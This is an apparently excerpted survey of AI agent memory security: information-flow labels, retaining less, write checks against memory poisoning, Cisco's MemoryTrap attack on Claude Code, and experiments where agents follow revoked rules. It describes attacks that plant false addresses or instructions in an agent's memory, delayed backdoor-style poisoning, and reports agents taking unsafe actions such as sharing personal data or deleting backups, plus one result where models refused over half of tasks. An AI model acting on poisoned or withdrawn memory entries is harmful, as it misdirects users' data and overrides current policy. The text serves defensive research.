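MemLineage, SAFE-Mem and NeuroTaint each, at some point, either count everything the agent saw as a source or guess which inputs influenced the result. MemLineage's main tests counted everything the agent had retrieved. SAFE-Mem labels individual claims, but it gives each claim the lowest authority of any input the model could see while extracting it, unless the user has asked to keep the claim. MemLineage's influence scores and NeuroTaint's similarity tests are guesses, and a wrong guess either restricts harmless information or releases protected information.

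*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts the objection and calls carrying labels through language models an open problem. It suggests three lines of research but reports no experiments on any of them.

One option is to replace yes-or-no labels with amounts. The budget's label might show that most of its information came from the salary file and a little from the survey. Someone would still have to decide how much is too much, and MemLineage's threshold shows how easily a label can fall below the limit. A small amount of information can also be the whole secret, such as a single yes or no on whether the Leeds band goes above £60,000.

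Another method is to change or remove an input and measure how the agent's actions change. This is close to the test for noninterference and would also need many runs, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. NeuroTaint avoids rerunning the agent by having a language model predict the result. Even a test that reruns the agent could miss a source when two inputs support the same answer. If the file and the survey both give £62,000, removing either one alone leaves the budget unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

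The third is to look inside the model and build a simpler description of its computation that software could trace like an ordinary program. If the description were accurate, the software could distinguish a budget based on the file from one based on the survey, even when the totals were identical. Building the description would also require access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through a provider's interface usually do not have.

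Engineers also have to decide how finely to label what goes into the model. They can follow existing boundaries, giving one label to each message or to all the text from one website. These boundaries are easy to record, but one message may contain both the Leeds pay band and the office's opening hours. A single label restricting the pay band would also restrict the opening hours, so the assistant could not tell the colleague when the office closes.

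## The case for retaining less

A governed store and labels are both ways to control the Leeds figure after the office assistant has saved it. The fourth view is that the assistant should not have saved it. Then nobody would have to restrict access to the figure, label it, or find its copies later. On this view, an agent should save something only when a stated rule allows it, instead of saving by default.

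European data protection law calls the underlying principle data minimisation: an organisation should handle only the personal data it needs for a particular purpose. The law also requires protection by default and gives people a right to erasure. However, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, point out that the law does not specify how an assistant should turn a conversation into lasting memory. They treat using information now and keeping it for later as separate decisions. The manager needed the assistant to read the salary file on Monday, but the assistant did not necessarily need to keep the figure until Friday.

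Most products retain memories by default. According to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok have memory on unless the user opts out, while Mistral's assistant does not. Claude's memory is on for individual plans and off for companies until an administrator enables it.

Since August 2026, Claude has left sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics out of its memory unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists things Claude never saves, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers. Neither page mentions pay bands, and Claude does remember people's projects and professional context.

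The same update made saving more automatic, because Claude now writes to memory during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that this removes a pause in which the user might have decided the exchange was not worth keeping. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's memory as well, but now the entries remain until someone deletes them separately.

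### Fence: choosing in advance what to leave out

Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They derived 15 categories from 179 incidents: identifying information, health, finances, legal and administrative matters, career-sensitive information, sex and the body, romantic relationships, family, risky relationships with other people, emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, stigmatised activities, ethnic background, and beliefs. People often want an assistant to forget only part of a topic. Someone may be happy for it to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

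Fence is a prototype that uses these categories to decide what an assistant may save. All 15 are on at first, and the user can switch any of them off. A small local language model classifies each incoming message. If a message falls into a protected category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory before any entry forms, although the assistant can still use the information within that conversation. By default, Fence also deletes the conversation from its database after 24 hours. The user can extend this to a week, keep the conversation in the visible history without adding it to memory, or remove the protection.

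The prototype covers only what people type. Xu and colleagues recommend applying the same rule to documents and connected services, but they did not build or test this. Without it, an assistant could learn from someone's email what that person had kept out of the chat. This matters for the office because the assistant read the salary figure from a file, not from anything the manager typed. Fence would have reacted only if her own messages were recognisably about pay.

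The rule also depends on the classifier. Three researchers labelled 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, for all 15 categories. The model used in Fence found 82% of the researchers' labels, and 68% of the labels it assigned were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94%, and 66% of the labels it assigned were correct. Fence needs only one correct label to protect a message that belongs to several categories, so a missed label does not always cause a leak. But about a third of the labels from either model were wrong, and one wrong label can remove a whole conversation from memory.

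Fifteen people then tried Fence and an ordinary memory system on the same task. With the ordinary system, only three found the memory settings unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Twelve of the 15 found Fence's handling of memory easier to understand. The median rating for ease of understanding was 3.5 out of 5 for the ordinary system and 4.5 for Fence, and the median rating for trust was 3 for the ordinary system and 4 for Fence. Mental effort was slightly lower with Fence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

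Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger protection did not make the assistant seem less useful. Their study was unlikely to detect such an effect, because participants rated each system after one prepared task in an hour-long session and had no later conversation in which they might have needed what Fence had left out. Some participants anticipated this problem. One described chats that contain months of unrelated work and thought that excluding all of it because of one sensitive passage was "not ideal".

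### Clearing the agent's context after every round

An agent can also retain less of its own work while the software around it keeps a full record. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in SEAgent, which checks tool calls against its graph of the agent's interactions. SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each round, which starts with a user's request and lasts until the agent has no more tools to call.

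Ji and colleagues give reasons for clearing both the context and the graph between rounds. Keeping both produces false alarms. If an agent searches the web in one round and the user asks for a photo in a later one, the old graph connects the two and SEAgent reports an attack. Clearing only the graph lets real attacks through. A web page might tell the agent to grant access to the user's location at the next request. That instruction would stay in the context and could affect the next round, but the new graph would show no link to the page.

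Some requests do depend on earlier ones, so SEAgent keeps a dictionary of every past user request and tool response. Each entry is marked with its origin and cannot be changed. When a new request arrives, a language model picks the relevant entries, and SEAgent adds them to the agent's context and restores their links in the graph. Because the model can only extract entries, it cannot rewrite a stranger's web page as a trusted summary. This avoids the gradual loss of labels that Ouyang and Hou found after repeated summaries.

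Clearing improved some results and worsened others. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, the agent got 68% of calls right with SEAgent and 73% without it. Accuracy fell from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools, but improved on tasks with one tool or at least three. In simulated travel and mortgage tasks, agents achieved more of their goals with SEAgent and used about a third fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. But users had to send 17% more messages in the travel tasks and 11% more in the mortgage tasks, because the agent no longer had the earlier details.

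SEAgent reduces what the model sees, but its dictionary still holds every tool response, including the contents of the salary file. SEAgent separates each user's history, which would keep Monday's response from the colleague, but the manager could still receive it on Friday. Its labels are static, so Wednesday's change to the file would not by itself update the dictionary.

### Selective memory can also work better

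Saving less can improve retrieval as well as privacy. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls storing every interaction word for word "almost always wrong", because greetings and repetition make useful entries harder to find.

The most direct evidence comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They studied three agents that save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. One answered questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. In all three, the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. A good record therefore helps with later tasks, but a bad one causes new errors that the agent may also save.

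Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets. In the rows for approved tasks, either a language model judged the result or the researchers simulated a careful person by comparing it with the correct answer. The deletion rule removed records that the agent seldom retrieved or that had led to poor results.

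| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original records | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Tasks a model approved | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| The same, with deletion | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |
| Tasks with correct results | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
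| The same, with deletion | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, although the difference was tiny for the network-attack agent. The health-records agent got more than three times as many tasks right when it saved only correct results and deleted some records as when it saved everything, and it used about a tenth as many records.

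Xiong and colleagues found that selective saving and deletion improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over letting memory grow unrestricted. In their results, the average gain with deletion is about 17 points when the judge guiding these choices has the correct answers, but only 4 or 5 when the judge is a language model. For network attacks, the agent did worse with deletion guided by the model than when it saved everything, because the model sometimes discarded useful examples. An agent in ordinary use rarely has the correct answers to compare with.

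Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, though the researchers found similar trends with two stronger models. The results concern accuracy and have little bearing on secrecy. The Leeds note was correct and useful, so a rule that keeps good records would have kept it.

### What a shorter memory costs

The obvious drawback of retaining less is that people have to repeat themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude leaves out of memory by default and so cannot take into account when it later suggests recipes. A medical agent that forgets a drug allergy could be dangerous. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* therefore recommends setting the filter according to how much harm a missing fact would do in each application.

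Xu and colleagues argue that forgetting too much is the safer mistake, since a user can add a missing fact later but cannot easily undo unwanted retention. This argument holds when the user notices the gap and still has the information. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both saving and deletion reversible where possible. But a reversible deletion leaves a copy somewhere, and the office would have to govern that copy too.

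A rule for what to save also has to predict which facts will matter. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, avoid this by keeping every original observation and choosing what to use only when a question arrives. Their system hides a person's old employer when the question is where they work now, because the old fact would be misleading, and brings it back when the question is where they used to work.

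They then tested a version that had to build its memory before seeing the question. With GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy fell from 92% to 78% on questions about a long conversation, from 94% to 82% on facts that had changed, and from 74% to 56% on questions that linked several facts. Leaving outdated facts in use reduced accuracy even more, to 69%, 60% and 51%. So the agent needed to ignore outdated facts but did not need to delete them. These tests measured only accuracy, and an archive of everything would still contain the salary figure.

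The hardest problem for any rule about what to save is that harmless facts can be revealing when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session is sensitive, but together they reveal that the user is attending counselling, and where and when.

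Yang and colleagues wrote 288 cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems. Each case ended with an ordinary task that did not require the secret, such as writing a packing list. They counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the person to the service, the place and the date. The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it had retrieved memories, in 22.9% when it had the full history, and in none when it had no history. But without a history, it refused all or part of the task in 53% of answers, compared with 4% with the full history, and its average helpfulness was about half as high.

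Retaining less reduced disclosure. LangMem, the system with the lowest disclosure rate, passed on all the necessary details in only 60% of trials. When it did pass them on, the model disclosed the secret about as often as with A-Mem, the system with the highest rate. But a smaller memory was not always safer. In 15 of A-Mem's 40 cases of disclosure, the model had kept the secret when it saw the full history. Some of these cases may be due to chance, but selecting a few notes could also have placed the clues side by side.

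When several agents are involved, facts that are sensitive only in combination may never be in the same memory. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), an attacker questions agents that each hold a harmless piece of information and combines their answers. A rule limiting what each agent saves would not exclude any of these pieces, because each is harmless on its own.

### Applying the rule to the salary note

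Suppose the office tells its assistant not to save pay data. On Monday, the assistant reads the salary file, answers the manager and saves only a note that pay bands are in that file. On Friday, it has to request the figure from the file server again, so the server's ordinary check applies. The server refuses the request, whether it is made for the colleague or the manager, because both now lack access. If an administrator restores the manager's access, the assistant can help her again.

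Fence's categories nearly cover the figure. The examples for finances include income, and those for career-sensitive information include confidential work context. But Fence lets each user choose the categories, and the manager might well switch both off to get help with budgets. The people whose pay is in the file would have no part in that decision. A shared assistant needs a rule set by the office that covers files as well as messages.

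Even then, it would miss the two reports from which the assistant can work out the Leeds ceiling, since neither report states the ceiling. With the pointer, the assistant would also have to read the salary file every week for a manager who prepares weekly budgets, and a harness that logs tool results would write the figure to disk each time.

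## Can a check at writing keep bad entries out?

The Leeds note was accurate, and the office's problem was who could benefit from it. Memory can also contain false entries, or entries that somebody planted to influence the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email assistant that receives a message claiming a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the email goes to the attacker.

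Memory poisoning, as security researchers call it, happens when false or hostile text enters an agent's memory once and the agent trusts it in later sessions. Rules on reading do not help. If the false entry is a colleague's contact details, for example, the user is entitled to them and the store correctly releases them. A write check could act earlier by deciding whether the assistant may save the entry.

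Hostile text that misleads an agent during a conversation usually stops affecting it when the conversation ends. A poisoned memory entry may return weeks later "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with", as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia put it in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* The text can arrive in an ordinary email or web page, so there is no malware or stolen password for other security tools to find. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the study that introduced the MPBench benchmark, identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and nine weaknesses that let attackers exploit them.

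Most demonstrations so far have come from researchers, according to IT Pro, but Microsoft (2026) observed companies trying to influence which sources several AI assistants remember and recommend. The results varied by product and over time.

### Searching an entry for known patterns

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has an open-source write check called Agent Memory Guard. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens both writes and reads. Its detectors look for text that resembles a planted instruction, passwords and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also keeps fingerprints of entries that should never change, to detect tampering. For each kind of finding, the operator decides whether the program allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry.

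The project's benchmark has 40 attacks and 15 harmless cases. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the program caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms. The median check took 59 microseconds, too short a delay to justify skipping it.

The test included too few attacks to support much confidence in these numbers. Even if the 40 attacks were a random sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%, and the makers chose the attacks by hand. The results by category are weaker still because each rests on fewer attacks. The program caught 83% of the attacks involving sensitive data and missed two, which implies 12 cases, and the figures for unusual size imply only five.

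Fifteen harmless entries are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be as high as one in five. If it were 5% and the office assistant proposed 1,000 entries, 10 of them hostile, the check would stop about nine hostile entries and about 50 harmless ones. Someone would then have to review all the blocked entries, or the assistant would lose useful notes.

Each test started with a fresh copy of the program, which had no earlier entries to compare against. This made one of the three misses more likely, because the entry was large but within the fixed limit, and a comparison with its previous size would have exposed it. The other two misses were access keys that differed slightly from the format the detector checked for.

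The benchmark does not include an attacker who has read the program's rules, which are public. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the project, told Help Net Security that the current detectors are "a first layer" and that tests with attacks written around the published rules are planned. Knowing the rules would not help someone alter a protected entry, because the program compares fingerprints exactly. Detectors that look for patterns in free text are more vulnerable. An email that politely announces a new address might not match any pattern, even if its sender has not read the rules.

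### Stricter rules for what to save

Torres and colleagues designed their defence, AM-Sentry, for false messages of this sort. Without it, the agents they tested tended to save every interaction. Across five agent designs and four models, these agents saved about 98% of the hostile content, and the saved entries later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

AM-Sentry has a policy for saving entries, with three levels of strictness, each adding tighter constraints and more detection than the one below it. A separate screen can review entries when the agent retrieves them and remove any that contain hidden directions. Torres and colleagues tested each level with and without this screen, so their six configurations allow a comparison between stopping an entry at writing and catching it at reading. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success while only slightly reducing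 the agents' usefulness, which they measured with their own set of recall questions and office tasks.

The tests cover a realistic range of attackers, from outsiders who know only public information to employees or contractors who can write more convincing messages because they know the names of colleagues and current projects. None of them can see or change the assistant's memory directly. They treat the memory system as a black box, so their failures do not show how AM-Sentry would perform against someone who had learned its saving policy.

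An office also has to choose how strict the check should be, and a middle setting may not balance usefulness and risk. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) varied how readily 11 models saved entries, with and without poisoned material. Usefulness and risk did not change in proportion to strictness. A small change in the rule may therefore keep out a lot of useful memory or admit many more bad entries, depending on where the office starts.

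*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents that work with health records and found that attacks were far less effective when the agent already had legitimate memories. Experiments that begin with an empty store may therefore overstate the danger to an assistant that has been in use for months. The health-record tests used models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini.

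### Keeping doubtful entries on probation

A write check can postpone the decision to accept or reject an entry. MemGuard (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to OWASP's program despite the name, can keep an entry as provisional, so that it stays in the store but ordinary searches do not return it. The system is designed for agents that learn from their own tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a web agent edits the first row of a filtered table and saves this as a general method. The next time, the table is in a different order and the agent edits the wrong row.

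After each task, a language model called the verifier examines the record of what the agent did. It gives scores from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps ran properly, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them to get R. It also calculates a confidence value, c, from how consistent the verifier's judgements are. An entry becomes active only if

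R ≥ 0.70 and c ≥ 0.60

In a simplified example, scores of 4, 4, 3 and 4 convert to 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.69, so the entry narrowly fails. MemGuard may then reject it, keep it as provisional, or save it as a warning about what to avoid.

Some runs get a second examination before MemGuard makes this decision. It measures uncertainty as

u = ½b + ½s

where b is high when R is in or near a middle band from 0.45 to 0.65, and s is high when the scores disagree. If u exceeds a set threshold, the verifier examines the same run twice more, once with a focus on evidence and once on risk. The scores stay attached to the entry afterwards and influence whether MemGuard retrieves, merges or archives it.

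Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on four sets of terminal, programming and web tasks, and it had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. It beat the best earlier memory system by up to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the terminal and programming tasks. A version that used the verifier once and then discarded its scores did worse than the full system every time, which suggests that keeping the scores helped more than filtering alone.

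These tests measure whether agents learn useful lessons from honest mistakes, not whether they resist an attacker. The verifier also depends on evidence such as test results, error messages and confirmations on web pages, which suits a coding agent better than an office assistant. If the assistant sends a budget to the false address, the mail server reports a successful delivery, and the verifier could well give the run a high score. Rechecking the record would not help, because nothing in it shows that the address is wrong.

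### Effects that appear only later

An entry may look harmless when the agent saves it and stay harmless for several sessions. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague followed 2,614 simulated attacks through a series of steps, according to the colleague's account in The Conversation, republished by Stuff. The attacks were of four types, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The last two could pass checks on individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

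In some runs, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying and then less worrying before the attack took effect. An administrator who saw the agent return to normal could easily close the case too soon. The attacks were simulated, so the results show that delayed effects are possible, but not how often they occur in working systems.

Entries can also be harmful only in combination. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack that uses fragments that are harmless individually. A write check that examines each entry separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. Comparing a new entry with everything in the store could expose some combinations, but others may not form until an agent retrieves the entries together for a particular request.

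Tests of write checks therefore need to continue after the write. *MemoryDojo* (2026) runs an agent through tasks in order, starting each session with the memory left by earlier ones. The poisoned text enters through a tool result, and any later effects have time to accumulate. OWASP's 55 cases were separate, so they could not have shown such effects. A valid entry can also become wrong when circumstances change, and no check at writing could prevent that.

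### How far one entry can spread

Researchers at Cisco found a way to alter Claude Code's memory, which they called MemoryTrap, that affected every project on a user's machine. It began when the user asked for help setting up an untrusted software project and approved the installation of a package. Code in the package then changed the agent's saved notes and some of its settings. The effect lasted through new sessions and restarts.

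Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an access key. The agent recommended putting the key directly in a source file that the project would save and share, and gave no warning.

At the time, Claude Code loaded its notes into the system message, which gave them high authority. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed users' memories from that message in version 2.1.50. Cisco's Idan Habler, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, called this "the right fix for the path we found". The change gives a false note less authority but does not check whether a note is true.

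A write check in the agent's memory tool would have missed the change, because the package wrote directly to the files. This is the complete mediation problem again, this time for writes. Fingerprints could detect such a change if the notes were meant to stay fixed, but an agent must be able to revise its own notes.

A simple record of who wrote the entry might not have helped either. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user of a machine as fully trusted, and that scripts running under the user's account may intentionally change settings and memories. A record containing only "user" would be the same for a note the user wrote and one a malicious package wrote. To distinguish them, the record would have to identify the program as well as the account.

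Cisco's demonstration involved one machine. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler warns that a poisoned entry could also pass into another user's conversation or to a subagent, a helper that does part of a task. He describes "trust laundering", in which untrusted material mixes with trusted material and looks like normal reasoning. Labels that pass from an entry to any entry derived from it are meant to prevent this. In the office, a false entry would not have to spread, because all the staff already share one directory.

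### What the text of an entry cannot settle

Suppose the office assistant receives the same sentence on two occasions, "my new address is below". One email is from the colleague and the other is from an impostor, and both give an unfamiliar address. If the write check sees only the text of the proposed entry, n, its decision is

d = W(n)

Like the boundary check with the two hiring budgets, this check has to accept both entries or refuse both. Text is enough when the problem is in the text itself, such as a password, an obvious command to ignore the operator, or an entry far above the size limit. For the address, the check also needs the origin of the message, o, and the existing memory, M:

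d = W(n, o, M)

It could then compare the sender's address with the colleague's known address and detect that they differ. The result is still uncertain, since an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account, but the check now has a basis for treating the two emails differently.

Recording the origin is only useful if something acts on it. Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, a company that makes software for connecting agents to tools, tested a warning, placed before stored context, that another agent had written the text and that it might be out of date. Argha's abstract for a conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, reports that the warning reduced one class of context contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The abstract does not give the number of trials or name the models, and Argha acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

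This is a large reduction, but the contamination still occurred in a third of cases. AAIF, which is hosting the talk, calls the result "a terrible security boundary". The warning has the same weakness as Chen's restored rules, because it depends on the model reading and following it. Argha's fuller design records who wrote an entry and when, rates the risk of each write, and stores fingerprints of the related files at that time. If a file has changed since then, software can mark the entry as possibly out of date without relying on the model's judgement.

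Other problems can be detected only when the agent uses an entry. DriftGuard measures how much a retrieved memory contributes to a possible change in the agent's behaviour, instead of searching for suspicious wording. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that a monitor could detect risk from the retrieved entries before the model produced an answer. Either method could flag an address that decides where an email goes. But a genuine new address would have the same influence as a false one, so measuring influence can identify an entry worth checking but can't establish that it is false.

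The remaining option is review by someone who knows the facts, but there is little evidence on how well this works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of poisoned memories that take effect later, evaluated some initial defences but did not systematically test deletion, correction, user review or editing based on provenance. In the address example, the office could keep the old address active, save the new one as provisional, and have the assistant ask the colleague at the old address to confirm the change. If the old account no longer works, someone will have to call the colleague instead.

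## Does revoking a stored fact or permission change what the agent does?

When an entry becomes wrong after the assistant has saved it, someone has to revoke it. They might revoke a stored fact or rule, such as an old pay ceiling, or a permission, such as the manager's access to the salary file. Many memory systems revoke a fact by marking it as no longer valid instead of deleting it, so people can still look up what was true in the past. The mark has no effect unless software acts on it before the agent reads the entry.

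*Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers loaded each system with a withdrawn rule and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and recorded which rules the system returned and what the agent did.

### Three ways a revocation fails

In one of the nine scenarios, an agent has to decide whether to approve a software release. An old policy lets a single reviewer approve a release, and the new policy forbids this. The agent receives the text of the stored rules but not their dates or marks. The researchers describe this as the usual way to build such an application. Nine models went through each scenario ten times, making 810 trials for each configuration.

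The researchers either wrote both rules as records in the system's own format or had the system interpret plain text saying that one rule had replaced the other.

| System | Rules written directly | Rules given as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the withdrawn rule despite its mark | Recorded the change in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld the withdrawn rule by default | Recorded no changes |
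| langmem | Removed the withdrawn rule | Recorded no changes |
| cognee | Removed the withdrawn rule | Recorded no changes |
| Zep | Does not accept records already marked as withdrawn | Recorded the change in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from applications |

The systems in the table failed in three ways. When the input was plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both rules and never recorded that one had replaced the other. Zep often recorded the change but did not pass that record on to applications, so they could not use it to filter results. Graphiti made the record available to applications but still returned the withdrawn rule. mem0 did the same only in one configuration, where the researchers switched off its default filter to see what it was preventing.

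### How often agents followed a withdrawn rule

The main results come from Graphiti and from mem0 with its filter off, both tested with directly written records. Both returned the withdrawn rule in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti and 42.1% on mem0. They never took it on the same data when mem0's filter was on.

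The search ran before the model read anything, so 81 out of 81 means nine scenarios out of nine. The researchers attribute the ranking to wording. The withdrawn rules tended to be more absolute ("must be blocked" rather than "are monitored"), and searches by similarity favoured them. But they wrote the scenarios themselves, so a company's real policies might rank differently.

The rate of unsafe actions varied greatly between scenarios. Each figure below combines 180 trials on the two systems.

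| What the withdrawn rule said | Did the prompt forbid the action? | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data may go to outside vendors | No | 94.4% |
| Roll back software immediately after any failure | No | 87.8% |
| One reviewer is enough to approve a release | No | 77.8% |
| Grant access (an instruction, not a policy) | No | 63.9% |
| Delete all backups if a breach is suspected | Yes | 46.1% |
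| Staff may read full card numbers aloud | Yes | 13.9% |
| One operator may transfer up to $1,000,000 | Yes | 3.9% |
| Skip multi-factor authentication when in a hurry | Yes | 0.6% |
| Delete audit logs older than 24 hours | Yes | 0.0% |

A prohibition in the prompt seems to help, but no scenario was run both with and without one. Models may have refused some of these actions anyway because the actions are plainly harmful. The backup rule stands out because its prohibition allowed an exception with written approval and the withdrawn text claimed to take precedence.

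All nine models were affected, at rates from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. More capable models were not consistently safer, and GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in a third of its trials. Better reasoning could not reliably help when the context contained two contradictory rules and nothing to show which was current.

### Checking validity before the agent reads

With no remedy, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of the 1,620 trials on the two systems. Telling agents to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, since they still had to guess which facts those were. A filter that blocked actions conflicting with current policy reduced it to 18.1%, but in these trials the filter had the text of the withdrawn rules, which it would not have in ordinary use.

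When a filter in the store removed records marked as withdrawn before the agent read anything, the agent took no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials. We would expect this if the withdrawn text caused unsafe actions. Agents also took no unsafe actions in 2,430 trials on the configurations that never returned that text.

The researchers call the missing control retrieval-time validity, a check on whether a record is still current when it is read. Provenance and signatures cannot replace this check, because the withdrawn rule did come from the organisation.

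In a separate test, agents had decoy tools, including a command line and a way to send data out. They used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of 360 runs without a defence and in 2.2% with the store filter. A guardrail on dangerous commands did not lower the rate. It intervened in only nine runs, because the old rules permitted actions that it did not classify as dangerous. However, the guardrail was a weak check on actions. A policy engine like Fatmi's could have refused any release with only one reviewer, if someone had updated its policy when the rule changed.

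### A guard for stores without usable marks

A store filter depends on marks that applications can see. For stores without them, the researchers wrote a guard, a program that checks records on their way from the store to the agent. It first removes any record with a visible mark, then looks for pairs of records on the same subject that disagree and withholds the older one.

To decide whether two records x and y share a subject, the guard compares their sets of content words, W(x) and W(y):

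overlap = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

The overlap must be at least 0.45, and the records must contain opposite terms, have different numbers of negations, or give quantities with none in common. Suppose the office's store has a record that the Leeds pay band tops out at £62,000, and a newer entry gives £65,000. The guard would withhold the old figure, as intended. But it would also treat "the Leeds pay band tops out at £62,000" and "the Leeds pay band starts at £41,000" as conflicting, although they can both be true, and withhold the older of the two.

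An early version had a more serious fault. When records had no dates, it used the order of the search results, which were ranked by relevance, to decide which record was newer. On one store it withheld the current rule and kept the withdrawn one, raising the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When the present version can't date the records, it keeps both and reports the conflict to the application.

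When the marks were written directly, the guard did as well as the store filter because both read the same field. The guard did much worse when the systems had to detect the change in plain text. On Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. Zep splits a policy into several entries and marks only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 that Zep had marked. Unsafe actions rose from 81 to 83 on Graphiti and from 44 to 53 on cognee. The guard did better on mem0, where it left no unsafe actions in either configuration, compared with 5 and 24 under the store filter. Across all plain-text configurations, it withheld 22 of 132 records that were still current.

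In the plain-text results, agents without a guard took the unsafe action in 10% of trials when Graphiti processed the rules itself. The 44.2% for Graphiti applies to a store in which both rules are intact and the withdrawn one ranks first.

### Decisions that outlast the rule

Agents save their decisions as well as the facts behind them. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers stored the decisions from 714 runs in which an agent had made the unsafe choice. Later agents worked on related tasks with the store filter on.

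When the researchers wrote the decision as an explicit record, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. The filter removed the withdrawn rule but kept the decision, because it was a new record without a mark. Graphiti's ordinary process for adding memories stored only 12% of the decisions and marked about half of those as superseded, so later agents took the unsafe action in only 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

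Having another agent review the decision rarely helped when both agents used the same store. The reviewer received its own question and never saw the original proposal, yet it chose the same unsafe action in 341 of 354 cases. Even without the saved decision, reviewers agreed 82% of the time because their searches also returned the withdrawn rule. Applying the filter to every agent's reads prevented this.

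### Deciding what is current

The store filter worked because the researchers had supplied correct marks. In ordinary use, software has to detect that a new fact replaces an old one, and people often don't say so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which a change is only implied. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop assuming that the user will cycle. The best model tested handled only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it.

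A simple alternative, treating the newest value as current, can also go wrong. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) considers a value that changes from A to B and then appears as A again. If the assistant reads £62,000, then £65,000, then £62,000, the office may have reversed the increase, or the assistant may have opened an old copy of the file. No rule based on these three readings alone can be right in both cases. The store needs a trusted notice of the change from somewhere else.

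In *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes facts and fixed rules decide which are current. A new value replaces the old one only if its source is at least as trusted. In the paper's example, a user says a service runs on PostgreSQL 14, an old document lists 12, and a migration log later records 16. LEDGER keeps 12 only as a disputed value for auditors. It answers 16 to questions about today and 14 to questions about the time before the migration.

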